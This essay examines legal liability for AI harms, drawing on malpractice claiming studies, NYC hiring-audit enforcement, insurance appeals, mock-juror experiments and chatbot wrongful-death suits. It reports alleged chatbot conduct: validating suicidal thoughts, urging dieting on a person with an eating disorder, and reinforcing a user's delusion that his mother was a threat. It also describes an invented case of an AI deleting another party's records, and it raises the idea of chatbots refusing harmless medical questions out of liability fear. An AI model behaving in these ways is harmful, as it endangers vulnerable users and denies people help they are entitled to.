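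People also mistake ordinary automation for AI. About 1 percent of those surveyed said they had used a financial service in which AI made decisions or acted for them without fixed rules. When Consumer Reports asked for details, most described routine features such as overdraft protection or automatic transfers. The answers therefore give a fair estimate of how many people think AI has judged them, but a poor estimate of how many it has.

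People who are refused something important often suspect that AI was involved. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with and without disabilities for the American Foundation for the Blind. Its chapter *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* reports that 28 percent of disabled participants and 11 percent of non-disabled participants said an insurer or doctor had denied them some form of health care in the past two years. Among those denied care, 47 percent of disabled participants and 35 percent of non-disabled participants thought AI might have been involved or were sure it was. Neither the participants nor the researchers had any way to find out.

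Most Americans want companies and employers to tell people when they use AI. In the Consumer Reports survey, 92 percent agreed at least somewhat that companies should disclose when AI is involved in their financial services. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 76 percent want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants.

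People seem quite willing to hold somebody responsible when a survey tells them what went wrong. Consumer Reports asked who should bear the most responsibility if an AI agent made a financial decision without the customer's approval and lost her money. A third chose the financial company, and a quarter chose whichever of the company and the AI's developer was more at fault. Only 6 percent chose the customer. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that people said they would be slightly more likely to take legal action over a bad decision by an algorithm than over one by a human. But these cases were imagined, and the questions told people what had gone wrong. RAND's respondents had to work that out for themselves, and three quarters blamed nobody.

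### What people harmed by AI did next

No published survey appears to have measured how many people harmed by AI complained, sought compensation or sued. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed people about a related subject, online harms that AI might have generated. Two thirds had encountered at least one kind a few times, most often false information, financial scams or deepfakes. For each kind, at least 20 percent were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. Seeing a deepfake of a politician is also different from being the victim of one. The published results do not cover what people did in response.

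Silverman and colleagues collected accounts of more concrete injuries. One participant asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medication and spotted the mistake when it gave instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. Others described therapy chatbots that had validated suicidal thoughts or recommended dieting to someone with an eating disorder. The chapter does not record whether anyone sought a remedy.

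Surveys about other digital problems give a rough idea of what such people might face. In Australia, 67 percent of people who complained to a digital service were dissatisfied with the outcome, according to Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC) research described in UTS (2026). Three in four Australians support a free, independent body to resolve these disputes (CPRC 2026). The country's privacy regulator, OAIC, finds that relatively few people act on privacy problems, often because they expect a poor result or find the complaints process too complicated. Injured Americans gave RAND very similar reasons.

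*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) instead started from a public collection of AI incidents and looked for responses to them. It found 53 cases in which AI companies had provided compensation, some through legal proceedings and some voluntarily. Regulators and other government bodies imposed nearly all of the punishments, in 101 cases. These figures can't establish what share of victims received anything, because one incident may harm thousands of people and the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

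## Known wrongs compared with the claims that followed

Malpractice researchers can check who had a good claim, which RAND could not do, because hospitals keep records of how they treated every patient, including those who never complain. Doctors with no stake in the outcome can read a random sample of these records and judge which patients were injured by careless treatment. The researchers then search insurance or state files for claims by the same patients. This method counts victims who never suspected careless treatment and identifies patients who made a claim even though the reviewers found nothing wrong with their care.

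### Negligence in American hospitals

The best-known research of this kind is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients treated in New York State hospitals in 1984 and matched their records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients with injuries due to negligence, and only 8 of them had made a claim. After weighting the sample to represent all the state's hospital patients, the researchers estimated that 1.53 percent of patients injured by negligence had claimed. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few claims, but even the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is only 3.2 percent (the lower end is 0).

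The researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims statewide, or 7.6 injuries per claim. The share of victims who claimed was much lower than the 13 percent this ratio suggests, because most claims came from patients whom the reviewers did not consider victims of negligence.

New York had many lawyers and a lot of malpractice litigation, and malpractice insurance was turbulent in the 1980s. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study in two calmer states and found similar results. Both studies counted any demand for compensation as a claim, even if the patient never filed a lawsuit.

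| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients injured by negligence, in the sample | 280 | 161 |
| How many of them claimed | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated share who claimed | 1.53% (0 to 3.2%) | 2.5% (0.1 to 4.9%) |
| All claims matched to the sample | 47 | 18 |
| Claims without a negligent injury | 39 | 14 |
| Negligent injuries per claim, statewide | 7.6 | 5.1 in Utah, 6.7 in Colorado |

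In Utah and Colorado, badly injured patients were only a little more likely to claim than the rest. An estimated 3.8 percent of patients left with significant or major disability by negligence made a claim. If these patients suffered nearly all the harm, and every claimant recovered in full, q, the share of harm covered by damages, would be about 4 percent. A hospital that cared only about damages would then take only precautions that prevented more than about $26 of harm per dollar spent. This figure is rough because it rests on a handful of claims and one catastrophic injury can cost as much as dozens of lesser ones.

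Studdert and colleagues also compared 109 Colorado patients who were injured by negligence and did not claim with 256 people who made claims over care in the same year. Those who did not claim were 60 years old on average, compared with 41 for the claimants. Holding other characteristics constant, patients aged 75 or older had seven times the odds of patients aged 18 to 44 of being in the group that did not claim. For patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the odds were 3.6 times those of privately insured patients.

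The researchers mainly attribute this to how malpractice lawyers earn their fees. A lawyer who takes a share of the award wants clients who can claim years of lost wages, and retired patients can't. RAND, by contrast, found no link between injured people's income and whether they hired a lawyer. The two results are hard to compare because RAND's respondents all knew they were hurt, while some of the elderly patients in Colorado probably did not realize that treatment had injured them. If Studdert and colleagues are right, a company whose product mostly harms retired people can expect to pay for a smaller share of the harm than one whose product harms well-paid workers.

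### Disagreement over the reviewers' judgments

Anderson (1996), the chairman of a malpractice insurer, attacks the Harvard research in *An Epidemic of Medical Malpractice?*, objecting that the reviewers could not agree on what counted as negligence. Two doctors separately rated each record that nurses and records analysts had flagged, and the researchers counted an injury as negligent if the two ratings averaged "more likely than not". When a second team reread 318 records, it found about as many injuries as the first team, but not the same ones.

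Anderson also argues that many of the patients had little reason to claim. More than half of all injuries from treatment, negligent or not, healed completely within a month. Others happened to people who were already dying. He describes a man on life support with advanced lung cancer who died after his lung collapsed. The researchers attributed his death to the collapse, not the cancer. Families seldom seek compensation in such cases, and Anderson doubts anyone could design a workable system that encouraged them to.

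He is probably right about many individual patients, but his objections fall far short of overturning the main finding. If half of the 280 patients were not victims of negligence, and all eight claims came from the other half, the share of real victims who claimed would double to only about 3 percent. Minor injuries also matter more for deterrence than for compensation, because many small losses can add up to a large one, as they did for the heating company. The patients with serious disabilities in Utah and Colorado also rarely claimed.

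Anderson's strongest evidence is about the people who did claim. The reviewers found no injury from treatment in 26 of the 47 New York cases, and 40 percent of the cases in which they found no negligence still ended in a payment. He thinks this supports doctors' belief that patients often sue the wrong people.

His two main arguments are in tension here. If the reviewers could not reliably recognize negligence, they could not reliably establish its absence either. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, thinks the data are just as consistent with most claims being reasonably related to real injuries and negligence. Baker points out that the Harvard team itself identified 17 doubtful cases among the claims. In some, one reviewer had seen negligence and the other had not. Others alleged that a doctor had failed to diagnose an illness, which may have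 happened in a clinic and gone unrecorded in the hospital's file. Counting all 17 as negligent would raise the share of well-founded claims from 17 percent to about half.

Studies that started with claims and then looked for negligence also give mixed results. Studdert and colleagues cite one that found no negligence in 42 percent of claims against a large hospital, and another that judged 62 percent of claims against doctors insured by a New Jersey company to be defensible. Later work from Harvard concluded that fears of baseless malpractice suits were somewhat overblown, according to the news report *Harvard study* (2006). The share of claims that involve no negligence is therefore much less certain than the number of victims who never claim. Even if all 17 doubtful New York cases had involved negligence, 25 of the 297 victims in the sample would have claimed, or about 8 percent before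 weighting.

### Payments that do not depend on care

Claims against careful doctors also weaken deterrence, even though they make hospitals pay more, because a hospital has a financial reason to be careful only if being careful reduces what it pays.

Suppose a precaution would prevent ten negligent injuries a year at a hospital, each costing the patient $100,000, for a total of $1 million. If 1.5 percent of such patients claim and recover in full, the precaution saves the hospital $15,000 a year in expected damages. Suppose the hospital also pays $100,000 a year to patients it treated properly. It would owe that money with or without the precaution, so although its total payout of $115,000 equals 11.5 percent of the harm, it has no financial reason to spend more than $15,000 a year on preventing the injuries. If every award doubled, the hospital would pay another $115,000 a year, but the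 precaution would save it only $15,000 more.

An estimate of q should therefore count only payments that more care would have avoided. Counting all the damages an industry pays can make deterrence look much stronger than it is.

In New York, patients with a negligent injury were roughly twelve times as likely to make a claim as the average hospital patient, whose chance of claiming was about 0.13 percent. Most claims still came from other patients because about 99 percent of patients had not suffered a negligent injury. A hospital that became more careful could therefore expect somewhat fewer claims. Researchers have used changes in malpractice law to study whether hospitals respond to that incentive.

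### Few complaints about hiring software

Outsiders can seldom check automated decisions in this way, since the company using the software usually holds the records. New York City's Local Law 144 made a small part of the evidence public. Since July 2023 it has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law does not give applicants a right to sue over violations.

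Hardly anyone has complained under New York City's law on AI hiring tools. More than a year after the law took effect, the department that enforces it said it had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The New York State Comptroller later audited the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints in that period.

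Some complaints may have been lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But lost calls cannot explain much of the shortage of complaints. If the hotline also lost three quarters of real complaints, the two that arrived would mean that only about eight were made.

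The department had looked at 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. In a check similar to the Harvard reviewers', the Comptroller's staff went through the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods they used, and how the companies had posted the results.

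An applicant could hardly have spotted most of these problems, since she would have needed to know, for example, whether the auditor had a financial tie to the employer. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) similarly warns employers that a lack of enforcement does not mean they are safe, because violations often come to light only in structured reviews.

These 17 findings are weaker evidence than a doctor's finding of negligence. They are potential violations, several may involve the same company, and they concern the duty to test and disclose. Because the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, whether a company meets that duty doesn't show whether its software treats people fairly. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted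 most of the recommendations, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so the Comptroller's comparison leaves out employers that published nothing. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), tried to count them. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the software.

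Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. So two employers can use identical software and have different obligations. An employer that describes the score as one of several equally important factors does not have to publish anything, and job applicants cannot check that description. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

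*Null Compliance* uses its title as a term for this situation, in which missing paperwork could mean that an employer is breaking the law, is exempt from it, or does not use such software at all. The researchers could count the employers that complied, but could not calculate what share of the employers covered by the law they made up. Hospital reviewers do not have this problem, because a hospital keeps a file on every patient, including those it treated badly.

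Employers also have a reason not to publish their bias audits. These audits usually report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favors different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so publishing a low figure exposes the employer to a lawsuit. The fine for hiding it is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, which may be much less than a discrimination case would cost. Ramakrishnan describes the same incentive for AI developers deciding whether to test their models for dangers.

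The published figures are what one would expect if employers were withholding bad results. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Some of the auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is testimony from a small group, not a measurement, but the auditors had seen unpublished results.

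More audits have appeared since then. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 by November 2024. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies manage applications with software that often includes automated screening, but the audits covered about 2 percent of these companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that many tools' acceptable ratios might have fallen below 0.8 with complete data.

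### Denied health insurance claims

A person whose health insurer refuses to pay at least knows about the decision and can challenge it without a lawyer, but very few people do. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analyzes federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov to people who buy their own insurance. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 percent of the total. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials to the insurer, roughly 3 in every 1,000.

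KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials patients appealed, although its published counts give 63 percent. Patients therefore won somewhat more than a third of the time. Those who lose can often request an independent review, but they did so after only about 4 percent of unsuccessful appeals. In a 2023 survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to an independent review.

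Patients do better when they appeal denials of prior authorization. In 2025, marketplace insurers denied 18 percent of standard requests and reversed 43 percent of the denials that people appealed, according to the newsletter *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026).

People appeal only a tiny share of denials, but they give up less readily than that suggests. Some denied claims were duplicates or lacked information, and a doctor's office may have sent in a new claim that the insurer paid, though the old one still counts as denied. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave. Among insured adults who told KFF that they had had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal, which is still a small minority but about thirty times the rate per denied claim.

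Patients have sued several insurers over the use of algorithms in coverage decisions. In a Minnesota case filed in November 2023, the estates of two men accuse UnitedHealth of relying on a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care that their doctors considered necessary. The men had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, the federal program mainly for those over 65. The complaint alleges that the program has an error rate above 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that the company kept using the program because it knew only about 0.2 percent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth has said it does not use the program to make coverage decisions. In another case, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used an algorithm to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of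 1.2 seconds on each.

If the allegation about appeals in the Minnesota case is true, it is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Nine of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, and one correctly denied patient appeals and loses. Patients win 90 percent of appeals, although only 10 percent of the denials were wrong.

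The same uncertainty applies to the marketplace figures. Insurers reversed about 97,000 denials on appeal. The total number of wrong denials would be about 31 million if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, but only about 97,000 if every other denial was correct. Appeals data alone cannot show the true number. It could even exceed 31 million, because insurers decide the first appeal themselves and may reject valid ones, and because some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

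To narrow the range, somebody has to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, as the Harvard team did with hospital records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for Medicare Advantage plans in a 2022 report. Reviewers sampled requests for advance approval that large insurers had denied during one week in 2019, and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report from the same office found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75 percent of the denials that patients and doctors appealed from 2014 to 2016. The years and types of denial differ, but the gap is so large that anyone relying on the reversal rate would have greatly overestimated how often insurers were wrong. Assuming that denials were correct because few people appealed would also have been a mistake, since about one in eight was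 wrong.

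## Experiments on blame and changes in the right to sue

Reviews of hospital records and denied insurance claims show how few wrongs lead to a claim or an appeal. They do not show whether people go easier on a company when software did the harm, or whether companies would do more harm if even fewer victims sued. Researchers have studied blame by using invented cases, and harm by looking at what happened when patients' right to sue changed.

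### How mock jurors divide fault

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American adults act as jurors in invented lawsuits over generative AI. The researchers recruited them online, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four cases in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used the AI and the company that ran it.

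In the first case, a fan made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom. In the second, a man with kidney disease ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor, followed a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in the hospital. In the third, a novelist lost a book deal because a friend had uploaded his manuscript to an AI system that later reproduced parts of it for strangers. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted the records of a store that shared the server.

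Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

| Case | Judgments that gave the AI system some fault | Company's share once the AI system was excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | 16% | None, in 85% of judgments |
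| Fasting | 10% | None, in 91% of judgments |
| Leaked manuscript | 40% | 25 to 50 percent, in 62% of judgments |
| Deleted records | 37% | 25 to 50 percent, in 54% of judgments |

The company's shares of the fault come from about half the judgments in each case. Most participants cleared the company in the first two cases, and the facts supported them. Nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording or one made with other software, and the AI's diet plan was safe without the fasting. When the AI had clearly contributed, most participants gave the company between a quarter and half of the fault. In some cases they also assigned a large share to the victim, averaging 64 percent for the man who fasted and 41 percent for the store owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

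About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. In the leaked manuscript case, one of them assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. With the AI left out, the same participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user. The company would have had 55 percent if it had taken over the AI's share.

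That change lowers what the company owes from $55,000 to $30,000 if each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from the company when the user has no money, so the amount would fall only from $90,000 to $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The rule would not restore the money a victim loses when jurors shift fault to her.

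In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. That count overstates the problem, because it includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The victim or the user took on more than a proportional increase in 26 judgments, or 27 percent. Other participants moved the AI's whole share to the company, and one wrote that "its creator should bear the burden".

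The experiment also had no group that divided fault among the victim, user and company from the start. Real verdict forms do not offer the AI as an option, so it is unclear whether real jurors would treat victims worse because an AI was involved. Some participants may also have changed their minds simply because they were answering a second time.

### Rules that cut off a victim's award

In many states, a victim's share of the fault can decide whether she recovers anything. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, a victim who is 1 percent at fault gets nothing. A more common rule sets the cutoff at 50 percent. Under that rule, the man who fasted would get nothing if a jury assigned him the average share of 64 percent. In a state that only reduces the award in proportion to his fault, he could recover up to $36,000.

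Jurors who know about such a rule might lower the victim's share to save her award. To test this, the researchers taught some participants a threshold rule and showed them how much each party would pay as they entered their percentages. Two of the rules set a threshold for the victim's share, and two set the share at which the company could owe the whole award.

Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold among participants who had learned a rule with one, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned rules without one. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but across all four, the chance of a result on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and called it "a small adjustment". Participants who explained why they had crossed a threshold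 gave new arguments about the facts and did not mention the rule.

Real juries may adjust their findings to the cutoff more than participants in experiments do. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with a cutoff were less likely to put the victim's share above 50 percent. Other differences between the states could explain that result. But if jurors mostly ignore the cutoff, it eliminates many awards and lowers q, the share of harm a company pays for.

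### Whether people blame software less

People seem somewhat less angry about discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight experiments, mostly about an invented technology company that hired almost no women. In one, 770 Americans read that either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women low ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 among those who read about the specialist and 61 among those who read about the algorithm.

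Participants were less inclined to think that the algorithm was prejudiced than that a person was, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. In another experiment, participants who read that the software came from a firm known for treating women badly were as outraged as those who read about a human. Among technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest gap between their outrage at a person and at an algorithm, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the effect.

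Applicants would sue the company, however, and the results for outrage at the company are less clear. Before participants read about any discrimination, their outrage at the company averaged 24 if it screened résumés with an algorithm and 11 if it used a person. After they read about it, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiment closest to a lawsuit asked 225 men whether a company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their agreement averaged 67 when a person had rated the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had. The researchers had told them that the law required intentional prejudice, so the lower rating may reflect a fair reading of the law rather than leniency toward software. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) points out that most real discrimination by algorithms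 would not meet the American requirement of intent. This experiment did not test claims that do not depend on intent, such as the age claim in *Mobley*.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. In the survey by Treyger and colleagues, people judged decisions about jobs and unemployment more harshly when an algorithm had made them. They mainly thought algorithms made more mistakes and were harder to understand, and saw no consistent difference in bias. This may help explain why they were slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision.

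Most of these participants were judging what happened to somebody else. *For Me or Against Me?* studied people who received an unfavorable decision themselves, and reported that they reacted less negatively when AI had made the decision because they thought AI was fairer. A rejected applicant who reacts that way has less reason to look for a lawyer.

Anger may not lead to action either. In Akay's *When AI Discriminates* (2025), people in Turkey and the United States read about AI discriminating against women, humans doing so, or an unrelated subject. Neither account of discrimination made readers significantly more willing to join collective action for women's equal treatment.

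These results give some reason to expect that claims requiring proof of intent will be difficult, but they do not justify assuming that AI companies will be blamed less than others once the facts are known.

### What invented cases leave out

The researchers told participants in these experiments what had gone wrong, whereas real victims have to find out. Telling a researcher that you would sue also takes little effort or risk, but a real claimant may have to approach several lawyers, wait years for a decision and risk a reputation for making trouble.

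The mock jurors read a short description of the facts and decided without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. Real jurors also see an unusual selection of disputes, because they see only those that a lawyer thought worth taking and the parties failed to settle.

### Hospitals after states capped damages

To study whether lawsuits make anyone more careful, researchers need a change in the threat of being sued, and malpractice law has provided several. Between 2003 and 2005, five states capped noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for losses such as pain and suffering. A cap lowers what a hospital can expect to pay and gives lawyers less reason to take a case.

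Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable adverse events after such caps. According to an abstract of an earlier version, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, they measured safety with indicators developed by a federal health agency. They compared the change in the five states with new caps to the change over the same period in control states. Safety generally fell in the five states relative to the controls.

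This method removes any trend that all the states shared. It gives the right answer only if safety in the five states would otherwise have changed as it did in the control states. With so few states, an unrelated change in one or two of them could affect the result.

### Military patients who cannot sue

Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over malpractice by military doctors on a base, but their dependents and military retirees can. Any patient the military health system sends to a civilian hospital can also sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate what happens when doctors have no liability.

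Comparing active-duty patients on and off base would not be enough, because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways. The researchers therefore subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places:

Effect of immunity = (A_on − A_off) − (F_on − F_off)

Here A is the amount of care that active-duty patients received, F is the amount that dependents and retirees received, and the subscripts show whether treatment was on or off base. The researchers also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

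NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study that used data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Both of the study's methods indicated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient care by about 5 percent. Patients who could not sue received 22 percent less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, but they did not consider this conclusive.

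Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to do less. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* reports that in another study, of births in the military system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors with immunity performed about 4 percent more cesarean sections. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about being sued for a harmful procedure may avoid it.

Liability clearly changed what these doctors did, but the evidence on whether it made patients safer is mixed. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Black and Zabinski, 2015) described the results of earlier malpractice studies as weak and often null. A reviewer for Jotwell called the wider evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive". In a 2020 review of malpractice research by Mello and colleagues, most studies found no link between greater liability risk and better care.

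### Why the findings differ

The military result is surprising beside the result for damage caps, because taking away the right to sue should weaken deterrence more than limiting awards does. The results may differ because the studies captured different precautions. A doctor can order an extra scan for only those patients who can sue, but better infection control protects every patient in the hospital. Base hospitals still treated dependents and retirees who could sue, so they kept a reason to take hospital-wide precautions. The military comparison would therefore miss much of the value of those precautions, while a statewide cap weakens the hospital's incentive to take them.

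The outcomes also differ. Whether a patient dies often depends more on the illness than on the quality of care, so deaths are an imprecise measure of carelessness. Zabinski and Black found effects on certain non-fatal outcomes, which could worsen without a visible change in deaths. Active-duty military patients also tend to be healthier than other Americans, and their doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so they have less financial reason to order tests.

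### What weak deterrence would mean

Injured patients who don't sue lose compensation, but if liability hardly changes how careful hospitals are, more lawsuits would not make care much safer. They would also be expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

However, the effect may also be weak because so few injured patients file claims that the financial incentive is already tiny. Suppose q is 2.5 percent, about the share of negligently injured patients who claimed in Utah and Colorado. A hospital that cared only about damages would take only precautions that prevent more than $40 of harm per dollar spent. If a cap reduced payments by a fifth, q would fall to 2 percent and the threshold would rise to $50. The cap would affect only precautions that prevent between $40 and $50 of harm per dollar, and a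 study might easily miss the difference.

If half the harm led to full payment, the threshold would be $2. Studies of caps cannot show how hospitals would behave in that case, because they measure the effect of a small reduction in an incentive that was already weak. A null result could therefore mean either that missing claims do not matter or that they are the reason liability has so little effect.

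### From hospitals to AI companies

Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages a doctor owes. Unless the insurer charges careless doctors more, a doctor saves little money by being careful. A large AI developer that pays damages from its own funds has a stronger financial incentive to be careful, at least when it can afford the damages. A small business that uses AI and has an ordinary insurance policy may have a weaker incentive, like the doctor.

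AI developers also have more central control than hospitals, where safety depends on many separate decisions by staff. A developer can change one model and affect all its users. A single precaution may prevent thousands of injuries, so it can be worth taking even at a low q. Central control also makes neglect more harmful, because one skipped test can expose every user to the same flaw.

Doctors have reasons besides liability to avoid harm, since they meet their patients and can lose their licenses. An AI developer may never meet the people its system injures, some of whom are not its customers. Liability could therefore matter more for AI than for medicine, even if it adds little to doctors' other incentives.

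AI products also change quickly. Surgeons may perform the same operation for years, so a lawsuit over one patient can affect how they treat later ones. An AI developer, however, may have replaced a model several times before a court rules on the harm it caused, although the expectation of a judgment can still influence the design of the next model.

Fear of liability could also produce wasteful caution. A company might make its chatbot refuse harmless medical questions, much as doctors order tests that do not measurably improve their patients' health. Counting refusals or warnings would then show that liability had changed the product, but not that it had made anyone safer.

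Comparing states, as Zabinski and Black did, may not show whether the right to sue reduces harm from AI. If one state made suing easier and a developer responded by making its model safer everywhere, harm would fall in every state, and the comparison would show no difference even though the law had worked.

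## Who has sued AI companies over injuries so far

Since 2024, dozens of people have sued AI companies over injuries they blame on a chatbot. Most claims end before a lawsuit is filed, so these cases give some idea of which AI harms lawsuits can address. Most of what the plaintiffs say about the chatbots is still allegation, because no jury appears to have decided one of these cases.

### From one suit to dozens

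Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for chatting with invented characters. Garcia sued the company for wrongful death and for selling a defective product, and she accused Google of aiding it. According to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such claims. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, which Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called a first-of-its-kind ruling. The trial was due to start in November 2026.

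Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their 16-year-old son Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

On November 2, 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks suits against AI companies, listed six product liability suits over chatbots. Five were against Character Technologies over harm to children, and the sixth was the Raines'. On November 6, two law firms filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The next day, the site's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 suits.

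The total doubled that week because lawyers filed seven suits together, over harm that began months earlier, in or after April 2025. The number of suits can therefore be a poor guide to how many people were hurt and when.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google settled with several families, including Garcia's, so her case never reached trial. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

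People who had never used the chatbots themselves have also sued. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's belief that she was a threat to him. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his son Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, first led Jonathan to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport.

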